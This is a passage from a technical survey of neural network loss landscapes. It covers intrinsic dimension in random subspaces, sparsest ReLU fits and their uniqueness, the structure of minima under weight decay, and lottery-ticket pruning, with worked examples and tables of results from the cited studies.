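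The proof of the lower bound on nonzero weights also works for random subspaces. If the subspace's dimension d is less than N, then for almost all labels it contains no exact fit. These low intrinsic dimensions therefore apply to approximate solutions.

### Gaussian width and the threshold

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) explain the results in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* with a quantity called Gaussian width. Take a random vector g whose D entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The width of a set S is

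w(S) = ½ · average over g of the largest value of g·(x − y), for x and y in S.

The Gaussian width of a set S measures how far S extends in a typical direction. An m-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a width of about √m, so its squared width is roughly its dimension. For more complicated sets of points on a unit sphere, the squared width serves as a substitute for dimension.

Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, says when a random subspace through the centre of the sphere avoids such a set. In the form given by *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a random subspace of dimension d meets S with probability at most

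3.5 · exp(−(a − w(S))²/18),

where a is the average length of a random normal vector with D − d entries, about √(D − d). The theorem requires w(S) to be smaller than a. For example, let D = 20,000, d = 10,000 and w(S) = 80. Then a is about 100, and the probability of a meeting is less than one in a billion. The squared width is 6,400, and 10,000 + 6,400 falls well short of 20,000.

Training starts at w₀, so Larsen and colleagues replace each low-loss point by the direction in which it lies from w₀. These directions form a set on the unit sphere around w₀, whose squared width they call the *local angular dimension*. Their result is

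threshold training dimension ≈ D − local angular dimension.

This explains why a lower target loss raises the threshold, because it leaves a smaller solution set, and why a better starting point lowers it, because the set is closer and covers a wider range of directions from that point. For an infinite flat solution set, distance has no effect, and the ordinary rule of adding dimensions gives the threshold.

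The theorem rules out subspaces that are too small, but it doesn't guarantee that larger ones succeed. That guarantee exists only for sets that are convex on the sphere. For other sets, a large enough subspace is only sure to meet the convex hull, which fills in the gaps between the set's points. On a globe, a random plane through the centre often cuts the triangle between three cities, but has zero probability of passing exactly through any of them. The low-loss set of a neural network isn't convex, so using the formula to predict that a large enough subspace will meet it is a heuristic. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) adds that the local angular dimension is hard to compute for real networks. In practice, people infer it from the measured threshold.

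It is possible to estimate the threshold if the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If R is the distance from the start to the minimum, Larsen and colleagues' bound is

threshold ≲ Σᵢ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε).

Each steep direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and each flat direction adds nearly 0. Suppose 10 directions have curvature 100, another 990 have curvature 0.00001, and R is 10. For a target loss of 0.5, the sum is about 11, whereas an exact fit would need all 1,000 dimensions. At a smooth point of M, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues, so the sum approaches N as ε goes to zero. Intrinsic dimension can be far below N because violating most of the N constraints adds very little to the loss.

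Cheng and colleagues improve on this bound by including the direction of the minimum. Let Δᵢ be the distance to the minimum along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. For each d, find the number κ for which Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = d. The predicted loss of the best point in the subspace is then

½ Σᵢ κλᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) · Δᵢ²,

and the threshold is the first d at which this falls to ε. In their synthetic examples, turning the direction of the minimum changed the threshold by up to 37 times, with the curvatures and the distance unchanged.

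### What the experiments measured

Larsen and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet20 on several image datasets, in subspaces of up to 4,096 dimensions. On CIFAR-10 the networks had 25,600, 66,500 and 272,500 weights. They repeated the training three to ten times for each subspace dimension d. For the smallest network, they defined the threshold as the first d at which 90% of runs reached the target. The success rate rose sharply from almost zero to almost 100% as d increased. Consistent with the theory, a few steps of ordinary training before entering the subspace lowered the threshold for high accuracies, with one exception on MNIST.

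They also built subspaces from the main directions in which the weights had moved during ordinary training. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough to match the full network, which had trained for only three to five passes through the data. Finding these directions requires training the full network first, so this doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

All of these networks have fewer weights than equations. The experiments therefore support the theory about low loss, but say nothing directly about M.

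The table compares thresholds from the two studies that published them as single numbers. Li and colleagues used 90% of baseline accuracy as their target. Cheng and colleagues counted a run as successful if its training loss came within 0.05 of a fully trained network's, and reported the d at which half the runs succeeded.

| Network and task | Weights | Threshold | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 44,426 | 290 | Li and colleagues |
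| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62,006 | 2,900 | Li and colleagues |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 656,810 | 9,000 | Li and colleagues |
| Small fully connected, shrunken MNIST images | 6,634 | 939 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | about 6,000 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.2 million | 10,752 | Cheng and colleagues |
| bert-tiny, judging film reviews | 413,314 | 1,792 | Cheng and colleagues |

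These numbers depend heavily on the target. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only 10,000 images, and when they trained the full network better, none of the dimensions they had tested was enough to reach the new target loss. On 45,000 images, a subspace of about a million dimensions, 9.4% of the weights, reached 90.3% test accuracy, against 90.0% for the full network. The training method also matters, since SGD needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW for a small convolutional network. A measured threshold is therefore an upper estimate, because the optimiser may fail to find a solution that the subspace contains.

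The quadratic formula predicted the threshold for the quadratic approximation of the 6,634-weight network almost perfectly (1,480 against a measured 1,478), but real training succeeded from about 939. Training can evidently follow routes that can't be predicted from the loss's curvature at one minimum.

Pretrained models are an extreme case of a good starting point. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adapted the language model RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases by training 200 numbers, and got 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They found that larger pretrained models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights, which solved 91% of the school maths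 problems in the GSM8K benchmark. They used reinforcement learning, and supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

The 13 numbers control a structured change to the weights, not a position in a random subspace of all 8 billion. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses structured updates because global random projections can work poorly in larger models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that pretraining leaves a broad basin in which many directions improve the result, so a random projection has a good chance of including some of them.

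Low thresholds also occur without pretraining. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks learning to solve a differential equation reached the same loss when trained in a random ten-dimensional subspace as when all their weights were trained, though more slowly.

### Why random directions do better than weight axes

Gordon's theorem describes a typical orientation, while a sparse support lies along the weight axes and passes through the origin.

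The four-weight example shows how much this matters. A line through the origin in the direction x meets M exactly when x1·x2 + x3·x4 is positive, where the four numbers are its components along u1, v1, u2 and v2. This is true for half of all directions. It is false for all four axes, because the sum is zero there. The comparison for larger subspaces through the origin is similar:

| Dimension of the subspace | Random orientation meets M | Along the weight axes meets M |
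|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 89% | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

A slight tilt can determine whether a subspace meets the solution set. If the solutions are the points where u·v = 1, the horizontal axis contains none of them, but the line v = 0.01·u contains the solution u = 10, v = 0.1. The horizontal line v = 0.1 contains the same solution, so either tilting the axis or moving it off the origin is enough. The random subspaces in these experiments are both tilted and moved off the origin. They also change every weight a little, so every layer keeps its connections, whereas a sparse support may cut all the paths from input to output.

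Larsen and colleagues compared random subspaces with networks pruned after training, using larger networks. At high compression, the pruned networks failed because entire layers had lost their weights. Where the number of trainable weights was comparable, pruned networks did no better than random subspaces, except for one architecture on CIFAR-10.

Alignment with the axes can also help. In the linear system with both right-hand sides equal to 2, the x3 axis contains a solution, while a random line in four dimensions almost surely misses the plane of solutions. If a sparse network produced the labels, or something close to them, its support is a much better place to look for a solution than a random subspace of the same dimension. Whether such supports exist therefore depends on the data and the architecture, and cannot be determined from the dimension of M alone.

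## The sparsest network that fits the data, and whether it is unique

For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, there are exact answers about sparse solutions. With one input and one output, they can even be drawn by hand. Write the network as

f(x) = ax + c + Σₖ vₖ·relu(wₖx + bₖ).

Each neuron outputs zero on one side of the point x = −bₖ/wₖ and a sloping line on the other, so it adds one bend to the graph of f, where the slope changes by vₖ|wₖ|. The straight line ax + c adds no bends, and most of the theorems below neither count nor penalise it. Two neurons that bend at the same point can be merged into one, with any leftover straight line added to ax + c, so a fit with the fewest neurons is also one with the fewest bends.

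### Five points

Take the data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 7). The slopes between neighbouring points are 0, 1, 2 and 4.

Any fit needs at least two bends. The points at x = 0, 1 and 2 do not lie on a line, so the fit must bend strictly between 0 and 2. The points at x = 2, 3 and 4 do not lie on a line either, so it must also bend strictly between 2 and 4.

Two bends are enough. The function f can be zero until the first bend, follow a line of slope s through (2, 1) until the second, and then follow the line of slope 4 through the last two points. This fits the data for every s from 1 to 2. With s below 1 the graph would miss (1, 0), and with s above 2 it would miss (3, 3). The bends are at x = 2 − 1/s and x = (10 − 2s)/(4 − s), and the slope changes are s and 4 − s.

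| Fit | Bends at x = | Slope changes | Total slope change | Sum of their square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 and 2.67 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 2.73 |
| s = 1.5 | 1.33 and 2.8 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4 | 2.81 |
| s = 2 | 1.5 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| Joining the dots | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1 and 2 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Late second bend | 1.5 and 3.9 | 2 and 20 | 22 | 5.89 |

These fits are different functions. At x = 1.5, for example, the fit with s = 1 gives ½ and the fit with s = 2 gives 0. So there are infinitely many sparsest networks here, and reordering or rescaling the neurons does not turn one into another. A sparsest fit can also be very steep. In the last row, the second bend is at x = 3.9, so the graph has to climb with slope 22 to reach (4, 7).

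Counting dimensions gives the right answer in this case. Each bend has a position and a slope change, and the straight line adds two more numbers, so two bends give six numbers for five equations, leaving one free number, s. But the count can fail. By the same count, two bends would be enough for the zigzag (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 0), which needs three.

*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) describes all the fits with the smallest possible total slope change, and the sparsest among them. Joining the dots always gives one of these fits. The others can differ from it only around runs of consecutive points where the joined-up line turns the same way. A run of r such points needs r/2 bends, rounded up. The five-point example has one run of three, so it needs two bends, while the zigzag has three runs of one and needs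 three. The sparsest fit is unique around each run unless r is odd and at least three, in which case one slope is free. The paper also gives an algorithm that removes the unnecessary bends in time proportional to the number of points.

### Why weight decay does not settle the choice

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes w and v but not the slope change v|w|. Among the rescaled versions, ½(w² + v²) is smallest when |w| = |v|, where it equals |vw|. So if weight decay does not apply to the constant terms or the straight line, it favours the exact fits with the smallest sum of absolute slope changes, which is an ℓ1 penalty.

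Every fit to the five points has a total slope change of at least 4. To see this, consider

(f(4) − f(3)) − (f(1) − f(0)),

which is 4 for any exact fit. A bend at position t with slope change c contributes c·η(t) to it. The function η rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, stays at 1 until t = 3 and falls back to 0 at t = 4. Since η is never above 1, the sizes of the slope changes must add up to at least 4. They add up to exactly 4 whenever all the bends turn upwards and lie between x = 1 and x = 3. This includes every fit with s from 1 to 2 and the three-bend fit that joins the dots, but also fits with a thousand tiny bends. Weight decay of this kind rules out the wild fits, but it gives the same cost to fits with two neurons and fits with a thousand.

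### Exponents below one

An ℓp penalty replaces each slope change by its size to the power p (p is an exponent in this section, no longer the number of input coordinates). With p = 1 it is the total slope change, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the number of bends. For the two-bend fits with s from 1 to 2 it equals

sᵖ + (4 − s)ᵖ.

For p between 0 and 1, splitting a fixed total unevenly gives a smaller penalty than splitting it evenly, so the minimum is at s = 1. The last column of the table shows this for p = ½.

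*Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) proves several results about the exact fits that minimise this penalty. The paper writes N for the number of data points, which is n here.

- With one input and any p between 0 and 1, a best fit has at most n − 2 active neurons. It also has the smallest possible total slope change, so it is never one of the wild fits.
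- With any number of inputs, the limit of n active neurons from the previous section holds for a best fit too.
- For every dataset there is a threshold p\* such that, for every p below it, a best fit is also a sparsest fit.
- With one input, the best fit is unique for all but finitely many values of p.

According to a footnote in the paper, the last result treats two fits as the same if their slope changes have the same sizes, which can happen when the data has special symmetries. For example, changing (4, 7) to (4, 6) makes the slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the two-bend fits then have slope changes s and 3 − s. These are 1 and 2 when s = 1, and 2 and 1 when s = 2, so those two fits tie at every p. They still differ at x = 1.5, where one equals ½ and the other 0. The symmetry here is a reflection. Reversing the order of the points and adding a straight line gives back the same data and swaps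 the two fits.

In this example, an arbitrarily small change to the label breaks the tie. With (4, 6.01) the best fit has s = 1, and with (4, 5.99) it has s = 2. So the best fit is usually unique, but it isn't stable near the tie, where a tiny change in one label can move the prediction at x = 1.5 by half a unit.

The proof for networks with one input shows that a best fit can have only a few free slopes, each confined to an interval. The penalty is a strictly concave function of these slopes (it curves downwards), so its minimum is at one of the finitely many corners of the box that the intervals form. Two corners whose slope changes have different sizes can have equal penalties at only finitely many values of p.

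### Several inputs, and how hard the search is

With several inputs, each neuron bends the function along a line, plane or hyperplane, and a network with few neurons can still have many weights. Nakhleh and Nowak therefore penalise each incoming weight and constant term separately, after multiplying it by the neuron's output weight. As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches the number of nonzero incoming weights and constants in the active neurons. The XOR network relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) has four of these, while relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) has five, although both use two neurons.

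If the inputs are in general position, the sparsest fit has at most a constant times n nonzero weights. The previous section showed that generic labels need at least n, so this bound is tight up to a constant factor. Nakhleh and Nowak do not prove that the sparsest fit is unique when the inputs have more than one dimension.

Their method for inputs with several coordinates uses the fact that a neuron has only finitely many possible on/off patterns across the training examples. Within one pattern, the neuron's outputs on the training data depend linearly on its weights, so one can assign weights to every possible pattern in advance and search over those weights. For 100 examples, there are at most 9,902 patterns if the inputs have two coordinates, but up to about 35 trillion if they have ten.

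With weight decay, this reformulated problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima and its size is the main obstacle. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, note that the number of patterns grows only polynomially with n if the rank of the data is fixed. With p below 1, the penalty is concave and the search can get stuck at a bad local minimum. Suppose the last of the five points is (4, 6.5). The penalty sᵖ + (3.5 − s)ᵖ is highest at s = 1.75, so a descent starting from s = 1.9 ends at s = 2, even though the penalty is lower at s = 1. In larger problems, the number of corners can grow exponentially.

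There is also no known efficient way to compute the threshold p\*. The method given by the proof requires checking exponentially many corners. Without p\*, a user cannot be sure that a given p is small enough, even after finding the true minimum. These problems matter little for networks with one input, because the algorithm from Debarre and colleagues finds a sparsest fit directly.

The experiments are encouraging but small. Nakhleh and Nowak trained networks on two synthetic datasets with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 by repeatedly solving reweighted ℓ1 problems. On the one-input dataset, the network trained with p = 0.4 reached the sparsest fit. On random data with many inputs, all three values of p gave fits within the theoretical limit on sparsity, but the sparsest possible fit wasn't known. On both datasets, the penalised networks became sparse much earlier in training than networks trained with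 ordinary weight decay.

### Conditions for a unique fit

The function η from the five-point example is a simple dual certificate, a function that proves a fit has the smallest possible penalty. In *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026) use certificates to study when the best fit under an ℓ1 penalty is unique. They scale each neuron's incoming weights, including the constant term, to length 1, and penalise the sum of the absolute output weights. This is equivalent to weight decay that also covers the constant terms.

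A certificate assigns a number rᵢ to each training example and defines

η(u) = Σᵢ rᵢ·relu(u·xᵢ)

for every possible list u of incoming weights of length 1. For any exact fit, Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ equals the sum of vₖ·η(uₖ) over its neurons. If η stays between −1 and 1, no exact fit can have a penalty below Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ, so a fit that attains this value is optimal. Del Grande and colleagues show that it is the only optimal fit if two conditions hold:

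- η equals 1 or −1 only at the neurons that the fit uses.
- The lists of outputs that these neurons produce on the training data are linearly independent.

Under the first condition, every optimal fit must use the same neurons, and under the second, those neurons can have only one set of output weights.

In the five-point example the first condition fails because η equals 1 for every bend between x = 1 and x = 3. η cannot stay at 1 over an interval like this when the penalty covers the constant terms, because it is then linear on each of finitely many regions of the unit sphere and can reach 1 or −1 at no more than one point per region. Every optimal fit therefore has finitely many neurons, and the first condition can be checked on a finite list of candidates. The second condition is harder to verify in advance. Del Grande and colleagues give sufficient conditions based on which neurons are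 active on which examples, but call them "likely not sharp".

Penalising the constant terms also determines s, as long as the straight line remains unpenalised. A bend at position t with slope change c then adds |c|·√(1 + t²) to the penalty. Among the fits with s from 1 to 2, the penalty is smallest at about s = 1.87, where it is 9.930. It is 9.958 at s = 1 and 9.975 for joining the dots. The fit with the smallest penalty has two bends, but it is not the one that the ℓp penalty favours.

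Boursier and Flammarion proved in 2023 that the best fit of this kind is unique for networks with one input. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, show that the theorem needs all of its assumptions by constructing datasets with more than one best fit when the network has several inputs, when it lacks the free straight line, or when the penalty leaves out the constant terms.

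A unique best fit isn't necessarily sparse. Wang and colleagues study when it is, for labels that come from a simple model. In one case the labels are a linear function of random Gaussian inputs, and the network has a ReLU layer of any width plus a direct linear connection from input to output. If there are more than twice as many examples as input coordinates, with high probability the exact fit with the smallest weights is the linear function, with every ReLU neuron switched off. With fewer examples this fails with high probability. For 100 input coordinates, the network therefore needs about 200 examples to recover the linear function, while ordinary linear regression needs only about 100. The theorem is about the global minimum, so it applies to a training run only if the run reaches it.

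### The shape of the minima under weight decay

The results above concern which functions are optimal. Many weight settings can still produce the same function, and weight decay greatly reduces their number. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, calculate the full set of minima for a network with one input, m ReLU neurons, and neither constant terms nor a free straight line. Its function can only bend at x = 0, so it has one slope for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. The network usually can't fit the data exactly, and the results describe the minima of the squared error whether or not the error is zero.

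Without a penalty, the best fit imposes two conditions on the 2m weights. The products uₖ·vₖ of incoming and outgoing weights must sum to one fixed number over the neurons with positive uₖ, and to another over those with negative uₖ. The set of minima therefore has dimension 2m − 2.

Weight decay lowers the dimension to m − 2, because every neuron at a penalised minimum must satisfy |u| = |v|, which removes one dimension per neuron. For a network with 100 neurons, the dimension falls from 198 to 98. In the four-weight example, weight decay similarly shrinks a three-dimensional surface to a circle. The penalised minima all lie at the same distance from the origin, whereas the unpenalised ones extend to infinity.

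The number of separate pieces doesn't change, provided the penalty is weak enough to leave both slopes nonzero:

| Width m | Minima without a penalty | Minima under weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | two separate surfaces, each of dimension 2 | two separate points |
| 3 | one connected set of dimension 4 | one closed loop |
| above 3 | one connected set of dimension 2m − 2 | one connected set of dimension m − 2 |

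At width 2, the two pieces correspond to the two ways of assigning the positive and negative inputs to the neurons, as in the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1. At width 3, the spare neuron can gradually take over from either of the others, so the network can pass through all six assignments and return to the start. This loop consists of six quarter-circle arcs. Only two neurons are active at the points where the arcs meet, and all three are active in between. These six meeting points are the sparse minima, and they are all reorderings of one network.

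A stronger penalty can remove the nontrivial minima. Eshima and Yamada prove, for any number of inputs, that if one divides the network's output by its width and keeps the weight decay coefficient fixed, the only global minimum of a wide enough network has all its weights at zero. In their experiments, networks collapsed to zero when trained with SGD but not with AdamW. One likely reason is that AdamW applies weight decay as a separate step, which is not the same as minimising the penalised loss.

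Kim and colleagues find a more gradual change for networks with several inputs, which they call a staircase of connectivity. Let m\* be the smallest width that attains the best penalised loss. At that width there are only finitely many minima. With one more neuron, some of them join into a continuous piece, but isolated minima can persist up to a second critical width M\*, above which there are none. Once the width reaches the smaller of m\* + M\* and n + 1, the minima form one connected set. In the network that Eshima and Yamada studied, both critical widths are 2, so the intermediate steps disappear. With three or more examples, the general condition guarantees connectedness only from four neurons, but the direct calculation shows three are enough.

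The staircase comes from the shape of the solution set in the convex version of the problem. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, all the penalised minima give the same outputs on the training data. For each on/off pattern and each sign of the output weight, only one direction of incoming weights can appear. The minima can therefore differ only in how much each of finitely many neurons contributes. The allowed contributions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. A corner uses at most n neurons, because their outputs on the training data must be linearly independent. Moving between corners usually requires more neurons than either corner uses, which is why only narrow networks have separate minima. When the polytope has several corners, several neuron-sparse networks have the same lowest penalised loss under weight decay.

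## Sparse networks found by pruning, and how much they differ

The exact results above cover only networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, finding the best sparse version means choosing which weights to keep as well as their values. Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues note in *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) that this problem is NP-complete even for least-squares fitting, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The usual substitute is pruning, which means training a dense network and then deleting some of its weights.

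Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Suppose the four-weight example ends training at (1.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4), an exact fit because 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. Deleting the two smallest weights removes neuron 2 and lowers the prediction to 0.84, and a little more training of the remaining two weights brings it back to 1. But at (1, ½, 1, ½) the same rule deletes both output weights, and the network then outputs zero whatever values the remaining weights take.

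Deleting most of the weights at once usually works worse than iterative pruning, which removes perhaps 20% of the remaining weights, retrains the network and repeats. Ten rounds at 20% leave 10.7% of the weights. *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, loses almost no accuracy on ImageNet at 80% sparsity, but that its accuracy drops to 69% at 98% sparsity. Kuznedelev's group later reached 75.2% at the same sparsity by training for much longer and letting deleted weights return. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, far fewer than the number of equations it would have to satisfy to fit ImageNet exactly, so these networks have low loss but are not points of M.

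### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If one keeps the mask of a pruned network but restarts its weights at new random values, training usually ends at a worse network. Frankle and Carbin found a way around this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018):

1. Save the random starting weights of a dense network, then train it.
2. Delete the smallest weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, a step called rewinding.
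4. Repeat until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

The resulting subnetworks trained about as fast as the original network and reached comparable accuracy. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that dense, randomly initialised networks generally contain such "winning tickets", and that this helps explain why large networks train well.

The original procedure only works for small networks. For larger ones, Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to an early point in training instead of to the start. According to their explanation, as summarised in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), rewinding works once the network has trained long enough that copies trained separately from that point end up with no barrier between them.

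Three separate claims are easy to confuse here:

- Good sparse networks exist. Pruning after training shows this directly.
- One can train a good sparse network on its own, from its original (or early) weights. This is the lottery ticket hypothesis. Finding the mask still requires training the dense network first.
- A large enough random network already contains a good sparse network, and deleting weights is enough to reveal it. This is the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

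### Good subnetworks without any training

According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), Ramanujan and colleagues found that a wide ResNet-50 with random weights contains a subnetwork that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

The proofs rely on the fact that a few random numbers have many subsets. Suppose a linear network needs a connection of weight 0.4, and a random network has four routes between the same two points, with strengths 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. Keeping only the first three gives a total of 0.4. With 20 routes there are about a million subsets, so for any moderate target, some subset probably comes very close. Each extra route doubles the number of subsets, so the number of routes needed for an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε). Ferré and colleagues found the same rate for deleting individual weights.

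This argument greatly reduced the size that the random network needs. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) reports that the first proof, from 2020, needed a width of order d⁵ℓ² to imitate a network of width d and depth ℓ. Pensia and colleagues reduced the extra width to a factor of order log(dℓ), with twice the depth. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) gives the overhead in weights as a factor of order log₂(1/ε) for an error of ε, and log₂(1/ε) is about ten when ε is 0.001. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to the attention layers of transformers. *Double-Scoring* (2026) takes the existence of the subnetworks as established and addresses how to find them with roughly as much computation as ordinary training.

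These theorems prove less about sparse solutions than their name suggests. They assume a target network that already does the task, so they don't show that a small network can do it. They also don't guarantee an exact fit. A random network with D frozen weights has at most 2ᴰ masked versions, which can produce only finitely many lists of outputs, so they miss almost every list of labels.

They do suggest that many masks can give nearly the same function. In the example above, keeping only −0.3 and 0.7 also gives 0.4.

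### What counts as a difference

Two sparse networks can differ in three ways:

- **Their masks.** The usual measure is the overlap, the number of weights that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights have an expected overlap of about 5%.
- **Their functions.** The disagreement is the share of test examples for which the two networks predict different classes. It cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because two correct predictions always agree.
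- **Their position in the landscape.** There may or may not be a loss barrier on the straight line between them.

In the four-weight example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have no nonzero weights in common and a barrier between them, but they are the same network with its neurons swapped. So two networks whose masks overlap little may still be reordered copies of each other. If their outputs differ on any input, they are not reordered copies.

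### Tickets relearn the network they came from

Each training run of a winning ticket could in principle reach a new solution. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, tested this by comparing tickets with the pruned network that supplied their mask. They used LeNet5, a small digit classifier, at 95% sparsity and ResNet-50 at 80%, with five training runs of each kind.

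After training, ResNet-50 lottery tickets were at a distance of 39 from the pruned network, while networks with the same mask but random starting weights were at a distance of 216. There was no loss barrier on the straight line from a ticket to the pruned network, but there was one on the line from a randomly started network.

The tickets also computed similar functions. Averaging the predictions of several networks helps most when they make different mistakes. Combining five ResNet-50 tickets raised accuracy only from 75.7% to 76.3%, while combining five networks that had each gone through their own dense training and pruning raised it from 75.7% to 77.8%. Evci's group concluded that tickets mostly relearn the solution that pruning had already found. This makes sense because the mask comes from that solution and the rewound weights start near it.

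### Moving a mask to a new starting point

A mask refers to particular neurons, and those neurons take on different roles when a network starts from different random weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that this is why masks fail with new starting weights. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different starts and matched each neuron of A to the neuron of B with the most similar activity. They then reordered A's mask to follow this matching and used it to train a sparse network from an early checkpoint of B.

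For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, starting from B's weights gave 88.7% accuracy with the original mask and 89.4% with the reordered mask, while A's own tickets reached 91.2%. The gap to the tickets was smaller in wider networks, where the matching is also more accurate. On ImageNet at high sparsity, the reordered mask beat the original by nearly two points but was still well below the tickets. So neuron order explains part of the failure, and errors in the matching may explain much of the rest.

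The table shows the average disagreement between sparse networks. The MNIST and ImageNet figures come from Evci's group. The CIFAR figures come from Adnan's group and are all at 90% sparsity.

| What the networks share | MNIST | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and early weights (tickets) | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Mask, reordered to fit each new start | – | – | 10.7% | 27.8% |
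| Mask only | 3.5% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| Nothing (separately trained and pruned) | 2.1% | 16.2% | 9.3% | 25.9% |

Networks that share only a mask disagree more than separately pruned networks, which share nothing, but this is partly because they are less accurate (71.2% against 75.7% on ImageNet). Networks with the same mask can still learn many different functions. On CIFAR-100, combining five networks with reordered masks raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.9%, while combining five tickets only raised it from 75.4% to 76.0%.

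Two networks can compute noticeably different functions and still lie in the same loss basin. Adnan's group found only a small loss barrier between a ticket and a network with the reordered mask after aligning their neurons.

### Masks with almost nothing in common

Pruning from the same initial weights can produce very different masks. McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, ran iterative pruning from the same random weights on the real training set and on a distilled set, which consists of a few synthetic images optimised so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the real ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruning on distilled data with ten synthetic images per class used about 150 times fewer training examples and gave masks of similar quality. The positions of the zeros in the two kinds of mask were nearly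 independent.

Two copies of a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different data orders, had a loss barrier between them when they shared a mask found with the real data, but not when they shared one found with distilled data. The networks with distilled masks ended at a higher loss, which McDermott and Parhi attribute to distilled data leaving out information about unusual images.

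The two methods found networks of similar quality, but neither matched the dense ResNet-18 beyond about 40% sparsity. Both methods rewound the weights to their initial values. Even though the masks are independent, the trained networks could still do similar things with different neurons.

Other experiments suggest that the exact choice of weights often matters little. According to Saleem's group, Movva and colleagues pruned copies of a network trained on different data orders and found that the masks overlapped no more than by chance, unless the copies had shared some early training. Frankle and colleagues took masks from methods that prune before training and randomly shuffled the positions of the deleted weights within each layer, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

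For networks with one hidden layer, Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026) prove in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* that the masks from several methods that prune before training converge, up to reordering, to a fixed large-scale pattern as the network gets wider. In SNIP, one of these methods, the chance that a connection survives depends on the size of its input and the sensitivity of its neuron. Two such masks can have few weights in common and still be samples from the same pattern.

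### A downhill path that training misses

Evci and colleagues (2019) studied why training ResNet-50 from scratch with a fixed sparse mask ends at a higher loss than pruning. They found that the training loss decreased all the way along the straight line from the sparse starting point to the pruned solution, at every sparsity they tested from 80% to 98% and with either the original starting weights or new random ones. Training therefore did not reach the better solution even though a path of decreasing loss led to it.

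This can happen because gradient descent follows the steepest downhill direction at each point, which need not lead to the solution at the end of the line. For example, suppose a single neuron has loss ½(u·v − 1)² and training starts at (0.5, −0.55). Along the straight line to the solution (1, 1), the product u·v rises steadily from −0.275 to 1, so the loss falls throughout. But gradient descent with small steps never changes the sign of u + v, which is negative at the start, so it ends near (−1, −1). That solution is just as good as (1, 1), whereas in ResNet-50 the solution gradient descent reached was worse than the one at the end of the line.

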